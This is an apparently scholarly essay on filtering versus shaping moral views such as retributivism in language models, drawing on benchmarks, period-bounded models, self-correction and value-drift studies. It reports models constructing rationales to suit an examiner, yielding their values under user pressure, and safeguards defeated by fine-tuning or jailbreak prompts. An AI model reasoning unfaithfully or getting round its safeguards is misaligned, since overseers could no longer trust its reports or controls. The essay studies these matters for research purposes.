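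The gap between theories was small for some models and large for others. GPT-5's final answers scored between 76.2 and 81.3 on all five theories, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 73.2 on Kant and 55.6 on Gauthier. Chiu and colleagues suggest that models may do better with Kant and Bentham because academic writing discusses them more. If so, a developer who wants a model to reason well within a rival view should keep plenty of writing about that view in the training data. But Chiu and colleagues didn't vary the training text, and nobody had removed a theory from any of these models. Kant was a retributivist, but a good score on Kantian deontology doesn't show that a model understands desert.

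### Separating good reasoning from agreement

A retributivist examiner might give the shaped model low marks only because it recommends treatment. Chiu and colleagues tried to prevent this in their main set of dilemmas by scoring considerations and arguments rather than verdicts. For 30 cases, they had two groups of experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They also checked whether the 14 models' scores correlated with how highly each model ranked 16 values, such as justice and care, and found no significant correlation. With only 14 models, however, they could easily have missed a moderate one.

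A test can also reward a particular way of making a point. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this happened in *MoReBench*. They used a language model to check the 11,450 criteria for the public dilemmas and found that 44% were narrower than the benchmark's instructions allowed. Some combined several demands, such as requiring a solution to be "suitable and humane". When they made these criteria more general, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Broader criteria are easier to meet, so some increase was inevitable, and the higher scores don't prove that the models reasoned well.

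A different test by Zhu and Lazar is more useful to the developer. They asked models to write the marking criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, as the experts had, instead of discussing them. The lists from three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the experts' points. Lists from four small models covered 81.2% to 86.2%, although the same models' ordinary answers had scored only 53.5 to 58.4. A model may write a long list without knowing how to weigh the points on it, but the gap between the small models' lists and answers shows that when a model leaves a consideration out of an answer, this is poor evidence that it doesn't represent it. A tester could therefore ask the shaped model to list everything relevant to a burglar's sentence before asking what it recommends. Desert should appear on the list even if it has no effect on the recommendation.

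An examiner may also misunderstand a theory. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) proposes testing whether models apply an ethical stance consistently when the prompt varies. It associates utilitarianism with cold reasoning and virtue ethics with emotion. A test that scored models by this association would penalise a compassionate utilitarian. Similarly, an examiner who thought retributivists simply wanted harsh sentences would mark down a model for explaining that retributivists object to excessive sentences.

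Models may also produce reasons to suit the examiner. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) includes a transcript in which a model is asked what Nathanson's retributivism does not require. The prompt mentions that a professor chose humane treatment. The model considers what retributivism is about, wavers, and then constructs a rationale for the professor's choice. Someone who read only the finished argument might take it for independent reasoning. Testers can check for this by attributing a different answer to the professor and seeing whether the model's account of retributivism changes.

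### A sentencing dilemma

One of Chiu and colleagues' dilemmas concerns an AI system acting as a federal judge. A chief executive has embezzled $50 million from his employees' pension funds, and the law allows only two sentences, five years or twenty-five. Suppose also that he will never again control other people's money, and that the longer sentence would deter no more fraud than the shorter one. A court clerk asks the developer's three models which sentence they recommend and what the strongest objection to it is. Nobody has built these models, so their answers here are illustrative.

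The filtered model recommends five years, because twenty more would neither reform the man nor protect anyone. The strongest objection it offers is that a short sentence might encourage other executives to steal, but the facts of the case rule that out. If the clerk pasted in an essay by a retributivist, the model could summarise the objection but might not know whether the essay was typical of retributivism. Alternatively, the model might have absorbed enough retributive thinking from crime novels to recommend twenty-five years.

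If unlearning had worked perfectly, the unlearned model would answer in the same way. If the method scrambled activations, the model might recommend five years and then become incoherent when explaining the objection. After further training on tax law, it might explain the objection well, which would surprise a developer who thought the view was gone.

The shaped model also recommends five years. It says the strongest objection is that a man who took his employees' retirement savings deserves far more. It adds that some retributivists would also oppose twenty-five years if they thought it more than the fraud deserved. It explains that it gives desert no weight because it does not regard the man's suffering as good in itself, so a clerk who believes in desert can see where the two disagree. It also says that evidence of a deterrent effect could change its recommendation.

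If post-training had made desert harder for the shaped model to detect, its first answer might instead resemble the filtered model's. The shaped model would then recommend five years, raise concerns about other executives, and mention desert only after the clerk used the word.

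## Whether a model can correct its own values

A model can reason carefully about the embezzler's sentence and still start from the wrong values. If its preference for rehabilitation is a mistake, the developer who trained that preference may be slow to notice, so it matters whether the model could find the mistake itself.

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it answers, so self-correction usually lasts only for the rest of the conversation. It affects later conversations only if someone stores the model's conclusions or trains the model on them. Developers now train models partly on replies that models have revised, so the effects of self-correction could extend beyond that conversation.

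### Considerations that come only with a rival view

The argument that removal interferes with self-correction runs as follows:

1. To correct a value, an agent has to find a consideration that counts against it.
2. Some of these considerations come only with a rival view.
3. A model that doesn't represent the rival view can't find them.
4. Successful removal therefore closes off some corrections.

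The first premise is almost true by definition, so the second is the one to test. If a corrupted file changed a model's values, nobody would call the change a correction, even if the new values were better.

A theory that justifies punishment only by rehabilitation seems to recommend keeping a shoplifter in compulsory treatment even after ten years, if he still says he will steal again. C. S. Lewis raised this problem in his 1949 essay "The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment", arguing that once courts stop asking what an offender deserves, they lose the main reason for saying that a cure has gone on too long. A model without the idea of desert could still object that treatment takes away the man's freedom and costs the public money. But preventing enough future thefts might outweigh both objections, whereas ten years is more than shoplifting deserves however often he would steal again.

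This supports the second premise but doesn't settle it, because a model that kept a strong right to liberty might reach the same verdict without any idea of desert. Real cases of moral reform are better evidence of how often reformers needed something their own outlook lacked.

### Reform with old concepts and with new ones

In 1688 a group of Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, protested against slavery by citing the golden rule. A century later, British abolitionists distributed medallions showing a kneeling slave and the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" Their opponents professed the same religion, and the abolitionists were asking them to apply a familiar principle to people they had excluded.

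A developer in 1780 who filtered out every abolitionist pamphlet would therefore still have left the golden rule in the training data, and the model might have rebuilt the case against slavery from it. This counts against a strong reading of the second premise. However, Christians had known the golden rule throughout centuries of slavery, and slaveholders quoted scripture too, so knowing the rule evidently wasn't enough to make people act on it.

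The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson concluded from this history that moral inquiry should resemble scientific inquiry, with "experiments in living" and techniques for removing bias, according to the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre. If she is right, a model needs more than the right concepts to correct its own values. It can't try out a way of living, but it can learn from the records of people who did.

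Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes a reform that did need a new concept. Carmita Wood worked at Cornell University, where a professor repeatedly groped her. She quit and applied for unemployment insurance. She had no accepted name for why she had left, so she cited personal reasons, and the authorities rejected her claim. In 1975 a group of women who had been comparing such experiences settled on the term "sexual harassment". Fricker calls the earlier situation a hermeneutical injustice, a gap in a society's shared concepts that kept some people from making sense of their own experience.

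Before 1975, people might have described the professor's conduct as flirting or bad manners, neither of which implied that an employer had wronged a worker. This case fits the second premise better than abolition does, but nobody gave the women a rival theory. They formed the concept themselves from experiences that the available words described badly.

A language model has no job to lose and no colleagues with whom to compare experiences. It may receive similar complaints from thousands of users, but it usually handles each conversation separately. It probably depends more than people do on concepts that others have already written down, so the second premise is more plausible for models than for people.

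In *Losing Your Concepts* (1988), Cora Diamond argues that having a concept takes more than being able to sort things under it. One must also take part in a life where the concept has a use. By this standard, people could keep using the moral term "desert" after losing the concept, and they would find the loss hard to notice.

This problem affects shaping as well as removal. A shaped model might define desert and recognise passages that rely on it, yet never use it to blame, forgive or thank anyone. On a strict reading of Diamond, no language model has moral concepts, because none leads a life. A looser reading suggests that the developer could confine the training to sentencing and let the model keep using desert when it discusses apologies, prizes and pay.

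### Models that never read what came later

The nearest thing to a model that never learned certain moral views is one trained only on text written before a given date, which Owain Evans calls a "vintage" model in *Vintage Large Language Models*. Researchers have now built several from scratch. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest they know of in *Introducing talkie*, and Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) present TypewriterLM in *A Language Model from 1913*. Liu (2026) presents a Classical Chinese model in *Lüshi-1840*, and Kocur (2026) presents a Polish one in *Wieszcz-XIX*.

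| Model | Language and intended last date | Parameters | Training text | Later material found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | English, 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | Details of the Second World War and the United Nations |
| TypewriterLM | English, 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | The 1964 Civil Rights Act |
| Lüshi-1840 | Classical Chinese, 1840 | 983 million | 1.28 billion characters | At least four later books, and notes by a 1924 editor |
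| Wieszcz-XIX | Polish, 1918 | 47 to 349 million | 3.1 billion words | Translations and literary works, at most 0.38% of the text |

Asking a modern model to imitate the past is a poor substitute. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) had GPT-4o continue passages from books published from 1905 to 1914. A classifier trained to date prose placed most of the results in the twenty-first century, even when the prompt included twenty examples of period writing. Fine-tuning a smaller model on about 200 passages worked better. But experts asked to pick the genuine passage out of four chose correctly 56% of the time and picked the fine-tuned model's passage 30% of the time.

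Period-bounded models learn the prejudices of their period. Kocur warns that the Polish models make antisemitic statements, and Lüshi-1840 reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank. Levine and colleagues say talkie reflects the culture and values of its training text and can produce offensive replies.

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed record of such a model's moral verdicts. They took twelve topics from old opinion surveys: married women's paid work, contraception, abortion, euthanasia, the death penalty, spanking children, interracial marriage, sex before marriage, same-sex relations, women in high political office, police permits for buying guns, and the employment of an openly homosexual teacher. They turned each topic into an unfinished sentence, which the model completed with a one-word verdict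 and then a reason. They sampled 25 completions and picked one, giving priority to the verdict the model reached most often.

talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of the twelve. talkie called the death penalty for murder justifiable, because murder is "so dreadful that it cannot be too severely punished". Spanking a child was justifiable because it prevents worse behaviour, although talkie's verdicts on this question were divided. Interracial marriage was "unsuccessful" because racial differences disturb harmony. The reason about murder is retributive, while the one about spanking is preventive. Like a modern model, talkie had learned more than one way of justifying punishment.

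These verdicts are a limited guide to the period's morality. Yakura and colleagues chose contested topics and required the models to take a side. They restricted GPT-5.5 to positive or negative answers because it had declined to take a side in 94 of 300 initial attempts. On five of the eight topics from Gallup surveys, talkie agreed with the majority in the oldest available survey, but all of those surveys came after 1930.

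The verdicts also don't show that talkie lacked the opposing views, since arguments for racial equality were in print long before 1930. On interracial marriage, talkie may therefore resemble a shaped model more than a filtered one.

### Whether such a model could reach a later view

Yakura and colleagues had 240 people in the United States and Britain talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its verdicts. Before and after, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people today and people a century ago valued kindness and honesty. Those who talked to talkie rated the present 0.80 points below the past at first and 0.07 points above it afterward. In the GPT-5.5 group, the gap hardly changed, from −0.61 to −0.54. Neither group showed much sign of having reconsidered its own values.

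Some participants pointed out to talkie that its general statements supported equality but its judgements about particular groups did not. This is much like the abolitionists' argument, so it would be useful to know whether it changed talkie's verdicts. Yakura and colleagues describe what participants asked but did not measure this.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a period-bounded model can reach a later moral view, or accept one when a user argues for it. The closest evidence comes from a programming test in which Levine and colleagues showed such models examples of Python programs and asked them to write new ones. They counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The models did far worse than models of the same design trained on web text, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to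 an example.

Talkie's best answer came when it received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places and had to write the decoder, which it did by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. But ciphers and subtraction were familiar in 1930, so talkie was using an old idea in a new notation. The moral equivalent would be applying the golden rule to someone previously excluded, which is easier than forming the concept of sexual harassment.

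A model might also recognise a better view that it couldn't have produced. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. When a model's own answer scored badly, they gave it back to the same model as a multiple-choice option. Models trained to reason step by step could usually tell that it was weak. But the other options included a better answer, and a model working alone after rival moral views had been removed would have nobody to provide one. The questions also tested what suited a historical setting rather than what was morally right.

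One difficulty in testing for a later moral view is that later text can leak into the training data. TypewriterLM could recall the Civil Rights Act because library catalogues date some journals by their first issue, which let in later volumes. Luo and colleagues warn that later social values may have leaked in too, and that these are harder to detect than events. Tests on the trained model may miss leaked text. Liu's audit of the Chinese text found later material, but none of the tests on the trained model revealed it. If a model with a 1913 cutoff came to accept a modern argument for racial equality, leaked text could explain it.

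Modern AI systems also helped train some of these models. Levine and colleagues first taught talkie to converse using etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference books. They then applied preference training with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, followed by more training on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this influenced talkie's behaviour. It might also have made talkie more willing to agree with a modern user. The version without this training is available as talkie-lm's *talkie-1930-13b-base*, but it is harder to question. Yakura and colleagues describe the version they used as having no instruction tuning in one place and as instruction-tuned in another.

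Luo and colleagues tried to avoid modern influence by allowing only answers made from the words of a pre-1913 source passage, plus common function words. This rule would exclude "genocide", which was coined in the 1940s, but it might allow "sexual harassment", since both words are much older than the concept.

If talkie failed to argue for a later moral view, the reason might also be that it argues poorly in general. Underwood and colleagues found that talkie gave higher probability to period answers than other open models did, but that models trained only on historical text couldn't compete with commercial models when writing freely.

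A better test would use a concept that nobody had before the cutoff, such as sexual harassment. Researchers could describe several cases in period language, such as a foreman who makes a typist's job depend on tolerating his advances, and ask the model what each employer had done wrong. A model limited to the ideas of 1930 might discuss seduction and good character, while one that had formed the later concept would identify a wrong done to the typist as a worker. The researchers could then supply an argument for that conclusion and see whether the model applied it to a hospital or a university.

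The comparison models matter as much as the questions. Levine and colleagues trained a model with the same design as talkie on modern web text, which would help to show whether talkie fails because it lacks a concept or because it is generally weak. Liu went further by training three smaller models that differed only in the cutoff date of their training text. A moral version of the experiment could train copies of a model on the same text, with the writings that introduced the new concept added for only one of them. The difference between the copies would then show how much the view itself helped the model correct its values.

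### What researchers call moral self-correction

Researchers have tested modern models more, but on a narrower ability. Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic popularised the term "moral self-correction" in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), which examined whether models could avoid stereotypes and discrimination when asked to. The ability appeared at about 22 billion parameters and generally improved with model size and with training on human feedback.

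In one test, models decided whether to admit students to a law course. Without special instructions, the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, favoured white students over otherwise identical Black students by 3 percentage points. When the prompt told it to avoid discrimination and think step by step, it favoured Black students by 7 points, so race still affected its decisions.

Later studies have questioned how deep such corrections go. Guangliang Liu and colleagues found in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) that the instructions helped most when the model already ranked the right answer highest. They argue that the model finds a shortcut to acceptable wording while much of the problem remains in its activations. Zimo Qi and colleagues reported the same year that models that could improve their replies did not reliably distinguish the better reply from the worse.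 Liu and others add in *Discourse Heuristics for Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (2025) that models can often detect that a reply is immoral but have trouble identifying the cause.

In all these studies the researchers supplied the standard and the model tried to meet it. Similarly, in Kutasov and colleagues' training data, Claude rewrote its advice to fit a constitution that stayed the same. A model that values rehabilitation would do much the same if it deleted a vindictive remark from its sentencing advice. To correct the value, it would have to ask whether rehabilitation is the right aim, as Lewis did.

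The finding about highly ranked answers is still relevant. If reflection mainly helps a model choose something it was already inclined to say, then a model that is extremely unlikely to consider what people deserve will rarely start doing so by reflecting. Filtering can make a model that unlikely to consider it, and so can preference training that pushes a rival view's probability close to zero.

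A model could start to correct its values without a rival view by noticing where its own answers conflict. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites research on "moral hypocrisy", a gap between the principles that models endorse and their judgements of particular cases. But a model couldn't work out from consistency alone whether to change the principle or the judgement, which is why wide reflective equilibrium also considers other moral outlooks.

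### Being talked out of good values

Suppose a user spends an hour arguing that burglars deserve twenty years in prison, and the shaped model eventually agrees. The user might call this self-correction, but the developer would say the user had pressured the model into agreeing. A critic of shaping can argue that keeping rival views makes this kind of failure more likely, and that some values, such as the belief that slavery is wrong, should not be open to debate at all. Chiu and colleagues' experiment gives the worry some support, since models usually reversed their choice in a dilemma when an expert's argument for the other side replaced their own reasoning.

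Removal gives less protection than the critic assumes, because the user can explain the rival view in the prompt. A filtered model would then encounter the argument for the first time, without having learned any replies. Research on people suggests this is a weakness. In 1961 the psychologists William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis studied beliefs that people almost never hear questioned, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after meals. People who had read attacks on such a belief along with refutations resisted later attacks better than people who had read only arguments in its favour. Maini and colleagues' results suggest the same about models, since those trained only on safe text became the most likely to comply with harmful requests after further training.

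The critic is right that openness has a drawback. A developer could train the shaped model to understand the user's argument and still hold its position under pressure, but the same training would help it resist Lewis's objection. A model can be open to good arguments and closed to bad ones only if it can tell them apart, and neither removal nor shaping guarantees that it can.

### Telling correction from drift

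A model's values drift when they change without an adequate reason, for example because a user persists or because training has a side effect. Researchers can judge the direction of a change by comparing it with history. *ProgressGym* does this with 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and models that represent the people of each of nine centuries. An AI system questions these models and tries to learn how their values are changing. Its tasks are to track the changes, predict them, and interact with the models while its replies influence their values.

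The benchmark represents each model's values as a list of 19 numbers and compares the lists. On the anticipation task, the score at each step is

Σ<sub>m</sub> max<sub>k ≥ m</sub> s<sub>k</sub>,

where s<sub>k</sub> is the system's similarity to century k. Suppose there are three centuries. A system with similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 scores 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.8, while one with 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 scores 0.9 three times, or 2.7. Resembling the future earns more than resembling the past.

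This rewards agreement with whatever people came to believe, whether or not they had good reasons. A system that learned in 1960 that retributivism was declining would have predicted further decline and missed the revival. *ProgressGym* wouldn't detect that mistake, because each of its steps covers a century. Its historical models are also Llama 3 models trained further on old text, so even the thirteenth-century one started from a modern model. They are useful for studying how values might change over time, but not for testing whether a model can discover a view it never learned.

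*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), by *ProgressGym*'s lead author Tianyi Qiu and others, raises a different risk, that models and users may reinforce each other's beliefs. It reports sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of what people discussed with GPT models after new versions came out. Agreement between users and a model would therefore be poor evidence that either had corrected a mistake.

Checking what causes a change is more informative than checking its direction. A tester could give Lewis's objection to 100 fresh copies of the rehabilitation model, and give another 100 an equally long and polished argument that depends on an obvious falsehood. If 85 copies changed their advice after Lewis's objection and 80 after the bad argument, the quality of the argument would explain little of the change. Chiu and colleagues' test of replacement arguments did not include bad ones, so it can't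 show how much the changes in their models depended on the quality of the reasons.

The change should also cover every case the reason applies to, and no others. Lewis's objection implies that courts should release the shoplifter, and also a vandal who has spent ten years in treatment. It is not a reason to lengthen anyone's sentence. If the model began to recommend harsher punishment in general, or became less honest about unrelated subjects, something other than the objection would be changing it, as in emergent misalignment.

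Who presents an argument should make little difference to the model's response. *Tracing Moral Foundations* cites work on "moral mimicry", in which models adapt their moral justifications to the user's apparent identity. A tester could attribute the same objection to a prosecutor, a prisoner and a student. If the model changed its advice only when the objection came from the prosecutor, it was probably deferring to authority.

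Finally, the tester could remove the reason for the change by adding that the shoplifter had been free to leave treatment at any time. Lewis's objection would then no longer apply, so the model should return to its earlier advice or give a new reason for changing it. A model that had merely drifted would be more likely to keep the new advice and invent a justification. Even a model that passed all these tests could be wrong. It might, for example, reason well from the premise that suffering can be good in itself, and that premise might be false.

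## Whether people can revise the model's values later

A model can't retrain itself, even if it finds a fault in its own values, so people have to make any lasting correction. Suppose that ten years from now the developer comes to think that courts should at least not punish offenders more severely than they deserve. To revise the model, someone has to notice the fault, know what should replace it, have the means to retrain the model, and be willing to retrain it. Removal and shaping affect each of these conditions differently.

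The developer could instead wait and correct the next model. A new model won't necessarily have the old one's omissions, but it will if the developer reuses the same filters and training pairs. The developer therefore has to be able to revise those too.

### Noticing that something is missing

A mistaken preference shows up in a model's answers. If the shaped model recommends five years for the embezzler and adds that it gives no weight to what he deserves, a clerk who disagrees can complain. The filtered model's answer may look complete, and only a reader who already knows about desert will notice that it leaves desert out. Such readers are common now, but they would become rarer if people learned about punishment mainly from filtered models.

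Behavioural tests can help, but few existing ones would catch this omission. According to *Position*, tests for suppressed information mostly cover narrow subjects such as Chinese censorship or historical figures, and tests for political bias typically cover one country or the left-right divide. An auditor could instead ask the filtered model and an unfiltered one to list every consideration relevant to 100 sentencing cases, then have lawyers examine the items that only one model listed. The auditor wouldn't need to think of desert in advance, but would need a comparison model without the same gap.

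Probes are better at tracking a known preference than at finding a missing view. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) followed 15 aspects of models' alignment while they trained on new tasks, and found that changes in behaviour also appeared in the activation directions for related concepts. A developer could track a shaped model's direction for moral desert in this way. But to build a probe for a missing view, an auditor needs labelled examples of it, and so must already suspect that it is missing. The probe also has to test fine distinctions. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could still tell medical words from others, so a filtered model might still tell passages about punishment from passages about cooking. An auditor would learn more by testing whether the model distinguishes retributivism from revenge as well as an unfiltered model does.

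Records of the training data are the most direct evidence, provided they include what the developer discarded. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2026) suggests that people review a random sample of the filtered text, because documents are easier to check than activations. This can reveal harmful text that the filter missed, but it is a poor way to detect that the filter removed good text. Suppose one document in 100,000 defends retributivism. A sample of 10,000 unfiltered documents would have about a 90% chance of containing no such defence, so finding none in a filtered sample would be only weak evidence that the filter had removed any. If the filter removed 5% of all documents, including every defence of retributivism, then one in 5,000 discarded documents would be a defence, and a sample of 10,000 of them would have an 86% chance of containing at least one.

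*Position* notes that companies often keep their training data and alignment policies secret, and proposes showing them at least to independent auditors. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers to disclose training methods and data to the authorities. Such disclosure would reveal omissions only if it covered the discarded documents and why they were discarded.

### Knowing what to put in its place

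Once the developer has noticed the omission, they could, for example, make desert a reason to punish, or use it only to set an upper limit on punishment, as in Hart's theory. The shaped model could describe both positions, write sample replies for each and predict which sentences would change. The developer could then compare these before training anything.

The filtered model would be much less help. If asked to write replies that take desert seriously, it might produce demands for harsh sentences, which would be useless to someone trying to limit punishment. The developer could still consult philosophers and law libraries, but revision would then depend more on people outside the company. The shaped model's drafts would also need outside review, because its preference for rehabilitation may have weakened its account of the alternatives.

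### Tampering and legitimate revision

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a dilemma in which corrective training may not work if a model is too hard to change, but the model's alignment may be unstable if it is too easy to change. A training algorithm changes a model in the same way whoever runs it, so a safeguard that prevents a stranger from restoring a rejected view also hinders a developer who has come to accept that view.

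In practice, the developer usually has more resources than the stranger. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore hazardous biology to their filtered models, they used 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two specialised processors. Each model had originally trained on 550 billion tokens. The attempt was therefore

305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.055%

of the original training, or about one token for every 1,800. Ten times as much further training would still be only 0.55% of the original amount, and a hundred times as much would be 5.5%. An outsider might find the resistance formidable, since earlier safeguards failed far sooner. A company that had already paid for pretraining could continue well beyond the point where the test stopped, although nobody has established how much training would restore the knowledge completely.

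O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run a hundred training steps can probably run thousands. For biology, at least, good text is the scarcer resource. A developer who archived the removed documents would still have that text, but deleting them would give up much of the developer's advantage over an attacker. The developer also has a disadvantage, because a legitimate revision has to preserve the model's other abilities, while an attacker can tolerate damage to them.

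An archive is more useful if it records why each document was removed. O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. If these were of average length, they contained about 42 billion tokens, and training on all of them would take nearly 8% as many tokens as the original run. If the reasons were recorded, the developer could select the philosophy documents without including those on virology.

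A developer can also restore the rival view from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from an earlier point in training. A developer who uses unlearning or preference training already has a checkpoint that represents the view, because both methods start from one. After restoring it, the developer has to repeat only the later training. A developer who filters from the beginning of pretraining has no such copy unless it also trains an unfiltered model, which roughly doubles the cost. O'Brien and colleagues trained one for comparison and published it, but they withheld the filtered-out data as a precaution, which makes sense for biological threats but not for Morris's essay.

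The trade-off is less severe when a company keeps its model's parameters private, because the company can leave the model easy to retrain and protect the model's values by controlling who may train it. If the company publishes the parameters, anyone can change them, so built-in resistance to retraining becomes more valuable. Mistakes also become harder to correct because nobody can recall all the copies, as the *International AI Safety Report* points out in a passage quoted by O'Brien and colleagues. A view filtered out by mistake would stay missing from each copy until that copy's owner restored it.

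### Why a revision may not last

Revised values can also change back. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "elasticity" to mean models' tendency to return towards what they learned in pretraining when they are trained further. The resistance in the title is a statistical property of training and doesn't imply that a model wants to keep its values.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned three Llama models, saved copies at successive stages, and then trained earlier and later copies on each other's answers. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers always produced a lower training error than the reverse, but sometimes only slightly, as with 0.1719 against 0.1721. In another experiment, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen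 more safe or positive examples performed better at first, but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

Ji and colleagues explain the pattern by treating a model as a compressed record of its training text. Under their assumptions, further training on something else worsens the model's fit to each earlier dataset roughly in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

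|D₁| × Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| × Δ₂,

where |D| is the size of a dataset and Δ is the increase in the KL divergence between the model and that dataset. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more. For a model pretrained on 550 billion tokens and revised with 305 million, a change of 0.001 in its fit to the pretraining text would correspond to a change of about 1.8 in its fit to the revision. This is only a rough guide, because the derivation treats the datasets as if the model had learned them together, while in reality it learns them one after another.

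If elasticity applies to moral views, values shaped after pretraining should be easy to revise towards the pretraining text. That text contains plenty of retributive thinking, so a developer who had trained a model to prefer rehabilitation could probably restore some weight to desert. Accidental changes would tend in the same direction. Values set in pretraining should be harder to revise. If a developer filtered desert out of the pretraining data and later taught it through brief fine-tuning, the lesson would have a weaker hold than the pretraining, and further training on an unrelated subject such as tax law might undo it. Ji and colleagues accordingly think that cleaning the pretraining data can make a model's final behaviour easier to shape, though they consider it too expensive. The same effect would be a problem for a developer who later regretted the cleaning.

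The experiments by Ji and colleagues don't show that models drift back on their own, since they trained the models on opposite examples. A follow-up study, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, also found that the instability runs both ways. Models trained to misbehave returned to normal after a few steps of training on harmless answers. Huang and colleagues describe the pull that a model's current behaviour exerts against itself during fine-tuning. In the simplest version of their formula, which ignores similarities between words and between prompts, it is

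R = −p Σ aᵢ² + (1 − p) Σ bⱼ².

Here p is the probability that the model gives the wanted kind of reply, each a is the probability of a particular next word in those replies, and each b is the corresponding probability for unwanted replies. A negative R pulls the model away from the wanted behaviour. Suppose the model recommends rehabilitation 90% of the time and always opens those replies with the same word, while its other replies are split evenly among four opening words. Then R is −0.9 + 0.025, or −0.875. If the replies recommending rehabilitation were split evenly among ten opening words, R would be only −0.065.

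Their experiments fit this prediction. Safety training with varied replies lasted longer than safety training with a fixed template, both when the later training had nothing to do with safety and when the researchers deliberately trained the models on unsafe replies. Varied examples would therefore protect a preference for rehabilitation from accidents and attackers, but would probably also make the preference harder for the developer to change.

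Earlier training also had lasting effects that didn't show in the models' behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained models towards some behaviour, trained it away until the models scored close to where they had started, and then repeated the original training. The longer the original training had been, the faster the behaviour came back. A developer who reversed the shaped model's view of what people deserve might therefore get a model that gives the right advice but could quickly return to the old view. Huang and colleagues advise against auditing alignment by behaviour alone. Their largest models had 8 billion parameters, and they tested only training on example answers, so preference training in large models may have different effects.

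### Who decides whether to revise

The people able to revise a model may not want to. A government that benefits from a model lacking a political view has no reason to restore it. In *Position*, Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann argue that people can use alignment methods for censorship and manipulation as easily as for safety, because they work the same way whatever values their users choose. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision.

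Much of Ball and Hackemann's evidence comes from China. According to reports they cite, Chinese companies filter politically unwelcome text before training, and the country's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions for testing whether a model's answers are "safe". Developers must also have 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model refuses, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Western models have also shown signs of censorship when people write to them in Simplified Chinese, because so much of the available text in that script has passed through censors. As an example of a private company doing something similar, Ball and Hackemann cite Elon Musk's changes to the instructions given to his company's model, Grok.

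They rate filtering as the most expensive method, with the deepest effect. Preference training costs less and has shallower effects, while instructions given at run time are the easiest to change. A censor in a hurry would therefore probably choose preference training, but a reformer who later replaced the censor would find it easier to reverse than filtering.

Ball and Hackemann consider and reject the argument that alignment research should stop. On this view, adults should decide for themselves what to read, and prompts that defeat a model's safeguards provide a kind of "freedom insurance". Such prompts are much more useful after shaping than after removal, because they may get a suppressed view out of a shaped model but can't recover arguments that a filtered model never learned. Ball and Hackemann answer that models without safeguards would help criminals and endanger vulnerable users,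 and that safeguards will matter more as AI systems act with less supervision.

Ball and Hackemann argue that many countries lack suitable laws against abuses, and that in the United States the constitution may even protect some manipulation by private companies. They are responding to the objection that the danger is exaggerated because governments can already ban models and democratic courts can restrain abuses. Competition, which they recommend preserving, is a better reason for optimism. If one company's model ignores desert and a rival's doesn't, users can compare them, and the first company may lose customers until it changes its model. Competition doesn't help if all the companies train on the same filtered data.

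### Models that filter their successors' data

A developer can also pass the decision to a model. Young proposes training a model, having it remove unacceptable documents from its own training text according to a written constitution, training a new model on what remains, and repeating the process. If Cₙ is the text at round n and Mₙ the model trained on it, the next round keeps

Cₙ₊₁ = {documents d in Cₙ for which Mₙ's score for d is below a threshold},

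where a higher score means more objectionable.

The process must eventually stop, because each round can only remove documents from a finite collection. When it stops, the latest model filters nothing out of its own training text. If each round removes a fraction p of the remaining harmful text, (1 − p)ⁿ of the original harmful text is left after n rounds. With p at one half, five rounds leave about 3%.

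Mistakes would compound in the same way. If each round wrongly removed 10% of the remaining defences of retributivism, 59% would be left after five rounds and 35% after ten, and no later model could restore the ones removed. Young gives an example of a document that one model scores at 0.4 and the next at 0.6. If that document were Morris's essay and documents scoring above 0.5 were removed, the second model would discard what the first had kept, even though the constitution had not changed.

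Young argues that a model trained on clean text could still recognise harmful text because it would stand out as unusual. But a good argument for a rare view would also stand out, and removing rival views could become self-reinforcing, since each removal would make the remaining arguments look stranger. Young also assumes that much of the text to be removed, including ideological manifestos, adds little useful knowledge, but a historian of political thought would disagree.

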